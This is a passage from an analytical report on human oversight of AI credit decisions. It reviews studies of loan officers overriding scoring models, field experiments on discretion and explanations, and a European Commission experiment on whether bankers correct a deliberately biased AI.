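| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 (n.s.) |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 (n.s.) |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
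| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested data the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 (n.s.) | −0.60 |
| Approval around a national holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.85 |

All five signs of soft information were associated with better results over the year, as one would expect if the interviews were useful. The differences are modest, at CNY 220 to 460 per CNY 100,000 drawn.

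Some of the soft information the officers found could be documented. Court records show who is suing whom, and a builder's invoice can confirm a renovation. If the company supplied such facts to the AI, the officers' advantage would shrink. The value of a son's promise to help, however, depends on whether the officer believes him.

A long comment may also reflect an officer's wish to justify a decision to approve the loan, or greater care, rather than extra information. Officers who wrote more did somewhat better, but the study can't separate the effect of what they knew from the effect of how hard they worked.

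Written soft information may also become less useful as borrowers use AI themselves. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age* that generative AI makes borrowers' loan descriptions more alike, so the descriptions reveal less about each borrower. The resulting misallocation of loans reduced lenders' return on investment by about 15 per cent. Applicants have less chance to polish each answer in an interview, which may be a good reason to keep interviews.

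### Personal ties, targets and fatigue

Among personal connections, coming from the same province reduced officers' contribution the most, by one percentage point. Cases were assigned at random, so officers could not pick out borrowers from home, which makes this finding more credible. The shared background seems to have made officers more lenient rather than better at judging a borrower's story. Since the company already assigns cases by computer, it could easily avoid such pairings.

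*Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found similar evidence at a large American credit union. Soft information generally reduced defaults, but heavier use of it was associated with worse loans when both the officer and the borrower were men. Changing the AI's role might also reduce favouritism. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues) found that officers treated local and nonlocal borrowers more equally when an algorithm's lending decision was the default, but an advisory credit score had no such effect.

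Sales targets probably did the company more harm than hometown ties did, because they affected many more loans. Officers could earn larger bonuses by approving more applications, and a large screen in their meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues approved 41 per cent of the loans, and their contribution on these was 0.70 points lower. If the pressure caused that whole difference, it reduced the average contribution across all loans by about 0.29 points, more than the officers' estimated contribution of 0.21.

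The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks in the table. The biggest difference, 1.47 points, was for borrowers who had loans from other lenders. Chen and colleagues reason that AI is better than people at assessing these complicated cases, so officers who depart from its advice on them may be showing aversion. But in the earlier draft they used the same variable to measure a case's complexity, and an officer could do badly on a complex case while trusting the AI completely.

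Asking a borrower for data that the AI had already processed is a more direct sign of distrust. Officers who did so contributed 0.48 points less, but the gap fell to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other features. Some officers were confident in their own judgement, and the researchers' slides quote the claim that "we have better judgement than the model", based on more than ten years' experience.

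Officers also did slightly worse in the two busiest hours of the day and around national holidays. At the American credit union, officers who relied on soft information made worse loans on busy days, before weekends and around holidays. These conditions didn't affect how well they used hard information such as credit scores, which fits the idea that distraction may mainly impair judgments based on soft information.

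Fatigue is only one explanation. The company assigns officers at random, but it does not randomize the hour at which they approve a loan, and they may leave awkward cases until late in the day. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* describes this problem in a study of nurses who assess the urgency of telephone calls. The mix of calls changes over the day, so a change in the nurses' decisions need not mean they are tired.

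Tired staff might also refuse loans they should make. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank staff, describes a tendency to choose whatever takes the least mental effort. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* reports that the study covered 26,501 credit applications and found fewer approvals around midday than early or late in the day. The Chinese data cannot show this effect because they contain only approved loans.

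### When loan quality entered officers' evaluations

The company had no formal policy for evaluating its loan officers until 1 July 2024, when it began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months.

Favouritism seems to have declined. The loss on loans to borrowers from the officer's own province fell from 1.57 points in the first half of the year to a statistically insignificant 0.31 in the second. The loss on applications from customer officers in remote areas, whose reliability is harder for loan officers to judge, also nearly disappeared. Comments about family support became more valuable, and those about business prospects probably did too. The change between the two halves was not statistically significant for the other signs of soft information.

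But officers who had fallen behind their colleagues did even worse than before, probably because half of their evaluation still depended on volume and they now had to be careful as well as fast. Losses in the busiest hours also grew, from zero to 0.60 points. An employer that wants better decisions may therefore need to lower its volume target, which this company apparently did not do.

The new policy applied to all officers at once, so none stayed under the old rules for comparison. Officers also gained experience over the year. The study includes only loans whose repayments had all fallen due when the researchers collected the data, so its loans from late 2024 are probably shorter on average. Any of these could explain part of the change.

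A penalty for defaults can also make officers too cautious. If an officer stopped approving risky but profitable borrowers in July, the company would have lost business. The data would not have included those borrowers, so the officer's remaining loans might have looked better.

### How much depends on the imagined alternative

The company didn't use the AI's terms unchanged in 2024, so nobody knows what they would have earned. The study's AI-only baseline is a set of assumptions, and the estimate of what loan officers add is sensitive to them.

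Whether the officers raised or lowered average profit depends on the interest rate assumed for borrowers the AI wanted to reject. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) originally used the rate the AI had suggested, and estimated that the AI's terms would have earned CNY 13,377 per loan, CNY 223 more than the officers' terms did. In the 2026 version they used the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to someone else. This lowered the estimate for the AI's terms to CNY 12,109, which is CNY 1,044 less than the officers' terms earned.

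There is a case for the new assumption, since people the AI considered too risky might not have accepted a loan at its high rates, but it probably favours the officers. The officers themselves had set the previous month's rates, which were well below the AI's. If the AI had been in charge, the company would presumably have lent the money to other borrowers at the AI's rates.

The treatment of defaults is a deeper problem. The measure rests on the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Liu (2026) called this assumption the "most troubling" in a conference discussion of the paper. A larger loan can itself cause a default, and the measure cannot fully count such a default against the officer.

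The assumption is especially odd for the roughly 11,260 loans that the AI had recommended rejecting. Suppose the AI advises against a borrower but suggests a limit of CNY 100,000, and the officer lends that amount. If the borrower defaults and the company loses CNY 40,000, the baseline assigns the AI a loss of about CNY 40,000 too. The officer's measured contribution is then close to zero, even though following the AI would have avoided the loss. If the borrower instead repays and the company earns CNY 8,000, the measured contribution is again close to zero, even though following the AI would have meant forgoing that profit. The measure therefore understates both the harm from the worst overrides and the benefit from the best ones.

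This could mean the officers were worth much more than the estimate. The company brought them back because the AI was rejecting too many people, so some of the money might otherwise have gone unlent. In that case, the officers deserve credit for the whole profit on those 11,260 loans. If the company could have found safer borrowers instead, the officers deserve much less credit.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the defaulted loans, 16 per cent of the total, and most of the patterns held. That is somewhat reassuring about hometown ties and sales pressure. But the repeat analysis leaves out the loans on which an officer's generosity may have done the most damage, so it can't show that the assumption is harmless.

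The gain also comes largely from lending more. The change in the credit limit alone accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in how far profit differed from the estimate for the AI's terms. Adding the interest rate, the term and whether the AI had recommended rejection raises this only to 42 per cent. On average, officers approved 27 per cent more credit than the AI recommended and earned 9 per cent more profit. The company made about CNY 8.10 per CNY 100 of credit they approved, compared with an estimated CNY 9.50 on the AI's terms.

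The calculation discounts payments at the rate Chinese banks charge one another, but a small lending company probably pays more than that for its funds. A higher rate would reduce profit more on the officers' terms than on the AI's, because the officers' larger loans tie up more money. The officers' pay matters less. They approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, so a gain of CNY 1,044 per loan would come to about CNY 830,000 per officer, probably far more than it costs to employ one.

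The larger loans count as a gain only if borrowers with higher limits draw more. In the appendix example, the borrower used only half of the officer's limit and could have drawn the same CNY 100,000 under the AI's limit. The AI's terms would then have earned CNY 6,982, and the officer's contribution would change from a gain of 2.44 per cent to a loss of 1.05 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tested this alternative across the whole sample. The losses from hometown ties and sales pressure shrank but remained statistically significant. Of the five signs of soft information, only explanations of lawsuits and unusual cash flows remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and neither sign of fatigue did. The researchers say their conclusions stay the same, but that seems too generous. The evidence that hometown ties and sales pressure harm decisions is reasonably strong, but the evidence that soft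 information improves them depends heavily on how borrowers would have responded to a lower limit. The usual significance tests may also overstate the strength of the evidence because there were only 24 officers.

Finally, the data exclude applications that officers refused. This does not affect the average where the AI also recommended rejection, because there would have been no loan either way. But an officer who refuses a loan the AI supports, like the one who learned that the bakery was about to lose its hotel contract, may save the company a great deal of money or lose it a good customer. Liu suggests that the company report the number of these refusals. Liu also expects the omission to make soft information look more useful than it is, because the data leave out cases where an officer hears about a helpful son and still refuses the loan.

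From 2021 to mid-2023 the company followed the AI's decisions unchanged, so it knows how often borrowers defaulted on those terms. That evidence could help, although the rules on interest rates were different then. Liu proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the AI's approval threshold, who should be similar in most other ways. Su (2025) has registered a trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, to compare loan officers who have an AI assistant with the assistant alone and with officers working alone.

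The 2024 results may also soon be out of date. In January 2026, Caixin Global's *China caps borrowing costs charged by micro loan companies* (2026) reported that total borrowing costs were capped at 24 per cent a year and that the cap would fall to about 12 per cent by the end of 2027. The rules seem likely to cover this company, and if they do, even its officers' average rate of 14.51 per cent will exceed the lower cap. An AI that rejected too many applicants under the earlier cap would probably reject more under the lower one, and officers who overrode it would have less interest income to cover losses from their mistakes.

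## Lending experiments that changed how much discretion people had and what they saw

The estimate of what the Chinese lender's officers contributed depended on guesses about what the AI's terms would have earned. Experiments can avoid much of this guesswork by randomly assigning applications or lenders to different arrangements. In one experiment, software replaced human judgement on half the applications. A second gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. A third experiment varied how much loan evaluators saw of the applicant's file and the algorithm's reasons. All three used scoring models that predict repayment.

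### Car loans decided by people or by software

One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013, using software to decide whether to fund a loan and on what terms. The lender bought loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. It kept its human underwriters, and each application had an even chance of going to a person or to the software. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate.

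Both percentages are relative. In a conference presentation, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) gave the underlying figures, from about 2 million applications that led to roughly 140,000 loans. Profitability was 26.4 per cent on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's. The default rate was 1.6 points lower on the software's loans, which implies that 23 to 24 per cent of the underwriters' loans defaulted. The underwriters charged about 0.44 points less interest, even though their borrowers defaulted more often.

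These per-loan averages don't show which group earned more in total. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and a lower interest rate is more likely to win. If the underwriters' lower rates had won them about 10 per cent more loans of the same size, their total profit would have matched the software's, but the lender would have had to lend more money to earn it.

People and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the software did better on complex ones, which Jansen and colleagues define as loans whose defaults are hard to predict. The software's lead in profitability was about 4.2 points for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. This weakens the case for the common policy of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to people. A case that is hard to predict from the file is hard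 for a person too, unless that person knows something that is not in the file. These underwriters judged applications sent in by dealers and probably seldom had such knowledge.

Some of the shortfall had more to do with incentives than with skill. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125 per cent of the car's value, or $25,000 on a $20,000 car, underwriters needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Underwriters who wanted to win a risky borrower's loan therefore had a reason to keep it just under the limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. Their loans just below the limit did go to riskier borrowers, at unusually low rates. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' and profitability 7.5 points higher.

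The lender did not test having underwriters review the software's decisions. The experiment therefore compares software alone with people deciding in its place, but does not show whether those people would have overridden the software well. Kisat made a similar comparison with a digital lender in Pakistan, where loan officers and an algorithm reviewed the same anonymised applications. Default was 17 per cent lower with the algorithm.

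### A slider for suppliers who give their customers credit

Early evidence on giving people more discretion comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment with Credit2B, which scores business customers. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time, which the system turns into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. The study covered 428 suppliers with nearly 500,000 customers.

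On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider on each customer's page. It started at the amount the machine recommended, and the supplier could move it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" to reflect private information about the customer. These suppliers generally charged no interest, so the amount was the main thing they could change.

Suppliers without the slider also had some freedom to depart from the recommendation. Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommended line by an average of about 51 per cent in both groups. But many employers required a Credit2B report to approve credit, and some required a senior manager's consent for any departure from it. The slider changed the recommended line on the report itself, so staff could follow their own judgement and still have the right paperwork. After its introduction, the average departure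 rose by about 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the other group. Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and total lending did not detectably change.

Over the next two months, late payment fell 13 per cent more in the slider group. Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, which made up about 11 per cent of the private-company records in the researchers' analysis of how suppliers used the slider. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media.

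Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgement helps when a model has little public information about the borrower. Suppliers' notes on their customers make this plausible. One supplier noted a rumour that a customer had lost its largest buyer, which is similar to the news that changed the loan officer's mind about the bakery. Suppliers had written such a note in the previous year for 18 per cent of the loans on which they departed furthest from the model, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

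Another possible explanation is that a larger credit line earns goodwill, so customers pay that supplier before others. In one of the notes, an employee of a struggling customer promised that the firm would eventually pay because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. This goodwill would reduce late payment even if the supplier were no better than the machine at predicting who would pay.

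The results for customers with many suppliers are harder to interpret. Late payment among them seemed to get worse in the slider group, though the difference was only borderline significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers knowingly took more risk to win business, and they report a 68 per cent larger increase in orders. That estimate is compatible with anything from a rise of about 4 per cent to nearly a quadrupling. One would also expect the estimate for all customers to lie between the estimates for those with few suppliers and those with many, but both of those were worse than the overall estimate. The split is probably too noisy to show how competition affected the results.

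Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not preregister which groups of borrowers they would compare. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The finding about companies without social media would be more convincing if another experiment replicated it, preferably with a current model. More businesses now have some online presence, and lenders can learn more from it, so there may be fewer companies that only a supplier knows well.

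### Reasons that don't fit the recommendation

A slider lets lenders act on their doubts about a recommendation but does not help them decide which recommendations to doubt. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested whether seeing the algorithm's reasons could help them decide. In this field experiment, people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm under four conditions, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, by an amount that depended on the condition.

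The most useful signal was what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction. In ASU News, Lu describes it as a case where the factors the algorithm highlights appear inconsistent with each other. Suppose a shop assistant asks for an $800 loan. The algorithm recommends refusal and shows the three facts that weighed most in its assessment.

- The applicant has missed no payments in three years.
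- The applicant has had the same job for six years.
- The applicant's phone number is one month old.

An evaluator would expect the payment record and the steady job to count in the applicant's favour, so the case for refusal seems to rest on the phone number. The evaluator checks the file, finds the applicant moved to another city last month, and approves the loan. For another applicant, the algorithm recommends refusal because of two missed payments, five recent loan applications and a job that began last week. All of these count against the applicant, so the evaluator has no particular reason to object. Without the reasons, the evaluator would have seen the same recommendation for both applicants.

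The algorithm may be right despite an apparent contradiction. A long clean record and a sudden change of phone number might together indicate identity theft, and a model trained on many loans could have learned that pattern. The evaluator should investigate the contradiction and decide based on what they find.

According to Lu, showing the reasons did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and more effective. This makes sense if reasons can discourage an override as well as prompt one. Suppose an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 applications and evaluators override it on 50. Without the reasons, they might be right on 20 of those 50, so 890 of the final decisions would be correct. With the reasons, they might approve the shop assistant and leave the second applicant's refusal alone. If 35 of their 50 overrides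 were right, 920 final decisions would be correct, with the same override rate.

The gains in the experiment came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes by an algorithm that was already very accurate. Evaluators refused fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Evaluators disagreed more when their method of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but that difference alone did not improve the results. A lender would therefore gain little by hiring people just because their methods differ from its model's.

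In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, varying how much information evaluators had and whether they got explanations. Evaluators who had a lot of information but no explanations, or explanations but little information, added nothing to the machine's decisions. When they had both explanations and a lot of information, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone.

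Lu and Zhang attribute this to "rethinking", in which an explanation drew attention to a feature of the application and evaluators connected it with facts they had overlooked. For example, the machine might highlight an applicant's heavy online spending as a sign of risk. An evaluator who can also see that the applicant runs a market stall, and that most of the purchases are wholesale goods, may realise that the spending is on stock for the business. An evaluator with only the explanation could not check this, and one with only a long file might never connect the two facts. Rethinking also narrowed the gap in how evaluators treated men and women.

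The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Lu and Zhang have similar designs and share two authors, so they confirm each other less than two unrelated studies would. Their main results are compatible, because evaluators working with the machine can beat the machine alone overall even if most of the benefit comes from the condition in which they have plenty of information and can see the reasons for its output.

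### When a plain yes or no works better

Showing people more of an AI's output does not always help. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications, with a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. They trained an AI model on repayment data and randomly assigned participants to see no AI output, the model's exact risk score, or only whether the score was above a threshold. They tested thresholds of 30, 50 and 70 per cent, and their theory predicted that 50 per cent would work best.

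Participants who saw a yes or no based on a 50 per cent threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than those who saw the score. A perfectly rational person could not do better with a yes or no than with the score, which contains more information, but people often misjudge how much weight to give a probability. If a loan officer would refuse an applicant whose score is just on the approval side of the threshold, showing a plain "yes" instead makes the right decision more likely.

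In this experiment, participants' judgement of an application did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known, so they would have done best to follow the AI. The 4-point improvement closed 40 per cent of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's, which implies that even with the best display they remained about 6 points less accurate than the AI alone. The German savings bank's bankers were in a similar position.

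Before choosing what to show its officers, a lender can test whether they know anything useful that the AI's score misses. Officers would rate applicants without seeing the AI's output, and the lender would then compare defaults among borrowers with the same score. Suppose 200 borrowers have a predicted default risk of 10 per cent, and officers rate half of them as sound and half as doubtful. If 10 borrowers in each half default, the officers' ratings have added nothing, and the lender should show a plain recommendation or leave the decision to the software. If 4 of the sound borrowers and 16 of the doubtful ones default, the officers know something useful, and showing them only a yes or no could lead them to ignore what they know.

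Lenders also can't assume that people will read an AI's explanations if reading them is optional. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. They were less avoidant when the explanations appeared purely financial. In a separate experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. Displaying explanations by default seems better than putting them behind a button.

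### What people knew and what they could see

The experiments disagree about whether people improve on a model, but they also gave people very different things to work with.

| Experiment | What people could know beyond the model's output | What they saw of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues, car loans | Probably little outside the application | Underwriters decided in place of the software | Software earned 10.2% more per loan |
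| Dreyfuss and Hoong, simplified applications | Nothing that helped to predict repayment | Nothing, a score, or a yes or no | At best about 6 points less accurate than the AI alone |
| Costello and colleagues, trade credit | Their own dealings with the customer | A recommended credit line, with or without a slider | Late payment fell 13% more with the slider |
| Wang and colleagues, loan applications | Limited or rich information | A recommendation, with or without reasons | Joint decisions beat people alone and the algorithm alone |
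| Lu and Zhang, microloans | Little or much information | A recommendation, with or without reasons | Fewer defaults than the machine alone, but only with much information and reasons |

People generally do worse than a model when both work from the same hard information. They can improve on the model when they have information about the borrower that it lacks, as the suppliers did, or when they can see where it is likely to be wrong. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that officers at the Chinese small-business lender contributed more when they recorded soft information.

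The car lender's underwriters did worst on loans that were hard to predict, while the suppliers' judgement helped most with companies that had little public information. Both groups' borrowers would be hard for a model to assess, but the suppliers had traded with theirs. Before sending its hardest cases to people, a firm should therefore ask what those people can find out about them.

The microloan results complicate this account a little, because the evaluators seem to have gained something from recorded facts as well. But they only had to recognise a few cases in which the machine's reasons did not fit the rest of the file, which is much easier than predicting better than the machine on every application. Liu found that small-business loan officers already divide their attention in a similar way. They could use only a few of the hard facts that were useful to a machine learning model, and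 concentrated on striking ones such as a large jump in cash flow. They treated these as red flags that showed where to gather more soft information. Officers could also use an algorithm's reasons to decide what to ask about, and these would probably be a more reliable guide.

This explanation comes from comparing lenders that differed in many other ways. For example, the car lender's underwriters had an incentive to win risky loans, and the suppliers were deciding about their own customers. None of these experiments varied both what people privately knew and what they saw of the model. The car lender could have tested much of this explanation by adding a third group of underwriters who saw the software's decision and the reasons for it and could phone the buyer.

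### Why the results may not apply to written summaries

A language model's summary of an application, unlike the scores, credit lines and recommendations in these experiments, contains no single prediction that a lender could check against repayment. The lender could still compare default rates on loans that officers approved with and without summaries, but it could not tell from a higher rate which omission or misleading sentence was responsible.

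The benefit of seeing reasons is especially doubtful for summaries. Evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment noticed problems because the algorithm's main factors appeared to conflict. A language model tends to turn the same facts into coherent prose. It might write that the shop assistant "has a solid payment history and stable employment, but recent changes in contact details raise concerns about reliability", which includes all three facts but makes the refusal sound considered. The explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its recommendation, particularly if a separate scoring model made it and the language model only wrote it up.

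Summaries also reduce the information the reader sees. Lu and Zhang's evaluators improved on the machine only when they had both extensive information and explanations. An officer who reads a one-page summary instead of the file is closer to the condition in which explanations alone did not help. The wholesale purchases that explained the stallholder's spending are the sort of detail that a summary would leave out.

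Dreyfuss and Hoong derived the threshold for their plain yes or no from a model trained on repayment data. A language model's recommendation has no comparable threshold unless the lender has tested it against the outcomes of past loans. The success of the yes or no therefore does not justify letting a language model end its summary with "recommend approval".

A lender that wants to use summaries could show the scoring model's main factors separately, in their original form, and keep the full file one click away. It could then randomly assign officers to see the summary, the file or both, and compare how often each group's overrides turned out to be right.

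## A European Commission experiment: do bankers correct a discriminatory AI?

The lending experiments described so far mostly measured repayment and profit, but the AI Act requires human oversight partly to stop AI from discriminating. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight does this in an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking and the rest in human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants largely disregarded the AI's advice, but a biased AI still shifted their choices towards its bias.

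### A loan that nobody had to repay

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In a trust game, each applicant decided how much to return if a banker lent them 100 points, worth €4.30. The loan would grow to 300 points, and the applicant could return any amount from 0 to 300. On average, they chose to return 108. Applicants also spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job.

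Every borrower in this game has the money to repay, so repayment depends on honesty or generosity. In real lending, an honest borrower can lose a job and default.

The researchers used the results to train scoring models for lending and hiring. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. That does not guarantee fairness, because other data such as income can partly reveal a person's gender.

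Each professional then chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), shows a pair from the hiring version. Bankers saw the same layout but chose whom to lend to.

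| | Applicant A | AI's grade for A | Applicant B | AI's grade for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | ++ | Female | −− |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | ++ | High | ++ |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| **Overall grade** | | **+** | | **−** |

The overall grades are two levels apart, the largest gap the researchers allowed. Most of the gap seems to come from gender and nationality, since the only other grade that differs is age, by one step. Participants who used the generic AI had read that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They could also see the grade for each characteristic, so they had the information they needed to correct for the bias.

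### Bankers mostly ignored advice that would have paid

Even when the overall grades were two levels apart, participants chose the applicant the AI favoured only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one and rated the two as equally fair, even though they had read how each worked.

AI support did not raise their earnings either. The table shows the average results of the applicants they chose and of those the AI recommended.

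| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if bankers had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by applicants that personnel staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums if personnel staff had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Bankers without AI did no better than random selection. Those with the generic AI scored 10 points below the AI-only baseline. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the professionals later chose between and held no one back for a final test.

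If the figures are roughly right, accuracy and fairness also conflicted. Following the generic AI would have earned bankers about 5 points more per loan than following the fair one, so a bank that judged its model only by repayment would have picked the discriminatory version.

### How the AI changed who was chosen

Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. A woman had an estimated 54 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. An Italian had about a 47 per cent chance against a similar German, although that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

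The preference for women disappeared among participants with the fair AI. According to the conference paper, it turned into a preference for men among those with the generic AI, but the longer report describes this reversal as clearest among male participants and finds that the AI's gender grades had only a marginal effect. The evidence on nationality is more consistent. Participants chose Italians less often with the generic AI, and the fair AI did not remove German participants' bias against Italians.

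These results combine bankers and personnel staff. Without AI, bankers showed no clear bias by gender or nationality, so the initial preference for women came mainly from personnel staff. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about bankers than its size suggests.

### Why ignoring an AI does not cancel its bias

The AI's bias could sway participants even though they mostly ignored its recommendations. Suppose they see 100 pairs, each with a woman and an otherwise identical man. Without AI, they choose the woman in 54. A biased AI then recommends the man every time. Participants follow it in 10 pairs and decide the other 90 as they would have without it. They now choose the woman in about 49 pairs, so a slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men.

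The same behaviour would explain the 55 per cent agreement rate. If participants followed the AI in one pair out of ten and their choices matched its advice in half of the other pairs, they would agree with it in 55 per cent of all pairs.

Ignoring an AI at random reduces the influence of its good advice and its bias equally. To correct the bias, participants would have had to override the AI mainly where gender or nationality had decided the grade. In the pair shown above, they would have had to disregard those two lines and treat the applicants as nearly equal. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that participants generally did this.

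The effect of the fair AI on gender bias is harder to explain. If participants had followed its recommendation in one pair out of ten, and it had recommended women and men equally often, the women's share would have fallen only from 54 to 53.6 per cent. Participants may have given gender less weight because they read that the AI treated it as irrelevant. Some of the change could also be due to chance.

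The researchers conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. That is fair if the comparison is with people deciding without AI, but people almost certainly reduced discrimination a great deal compared with the generic AI deciding alone. In the example, the AI alone would have chosen no women, compared with 49 when people had the final say. But people did this by discarding nearly all of the AI's advice, including the useful part.

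The conference paper also concludes that participants followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured before choosing, and these preferences influenced their choices about as much whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. If participants had followed the generic AI only when they agreed with it, their preferences should have mattered more in that group.

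Even unbiased advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate. A prejudiced banker might accept a slightly worse loan in order to lend to a man. If the banker judges applicants poorly, they will sometimes overrate a woman and lend to her instead. Accurate advice would prevent those mistakes. The experiment found no such effect, but it was a weak test because participants used the advice so little.

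### Company interests came before fairness

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Participants generally liked using AI to process data but were more reluctant to let it guide decisions. Many believed they were better than the AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fitted together. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect the AI may have been better at this, since their models could take such combinations into account even though the screen graded each characteristic separately.

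In interviews, participants tended to side with the employer when its interests conflicted with fairness. Some said they would follow company policy even if it favoured certain groups. One asked whose perspective the AI should take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviews suggest that a bank cannot rely on individual staff to resist a discriminatory model that seems to serve its business. However, they cannot explain the choices of all 1,411 participants, who had no instructions from an employer during the experiment.

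Participants also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends setting clearer guidelines and monitoring the decisions people make with AI. Both measures seem sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

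Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people should override the AI because of factors that only a person can judge. Participants in this experiment knew nothing about the applicants that the AI did not, so such a guideline would have required them to follow the generic AI every time, which would have increased discrimination. A bank would also need to tell staff what to do when a protected characteristic has affected a grade, or preferably remove the bias before staff see the recommendation.

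### How far this applies to a bank

The experiment differed from real lending in several ways, and not all of them make the result less worrying.

- **Participants.** They came from commercial survey panels, and the researchers could not check the sample against official statistics on bankers. Of the 1,512 people who began the banking survey, 558 failed questions that checked their understanding, so those who remained were probably more attentive than average.
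- **Stakes.** Bankers' pay depended on one of their chosen applicants, and the 10 points they lost by not following the generic AI were worth about 43 cents. They had little reason to study each pair, and nobody reviewed their choices.
- **Task.** Experience with real loans may not help to predict generosity in a game. Bankers also had to choose between two strangers, whereas a loan officer can usually approve both applicants or ask for more documents.
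- **Warning.** Loan officers often don't know that a model is biased, and these participants did. That should have made correction easier. But the researchers had also asked them to rate the importance of gender and nationality, which may have suggested that these were acceptable reasons for a choice.

The low stakes and artificial task make the 55 per cent figure a poor guide to how often loan officers follow AI. The finding that a warning did not protect people from a biased AI seems more likely to hold for loan officers, because it does not depend on skill at predicting repayment. Lenders in Chan's experiment avoided explanations that might have revealed discrimination, whereas in this one the gender grade was on the screen and most participants still failed to correct for it.

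### Danish recruiters reduced an AI's bias

Later evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 job searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through them before searching the database themselves, or skip them.

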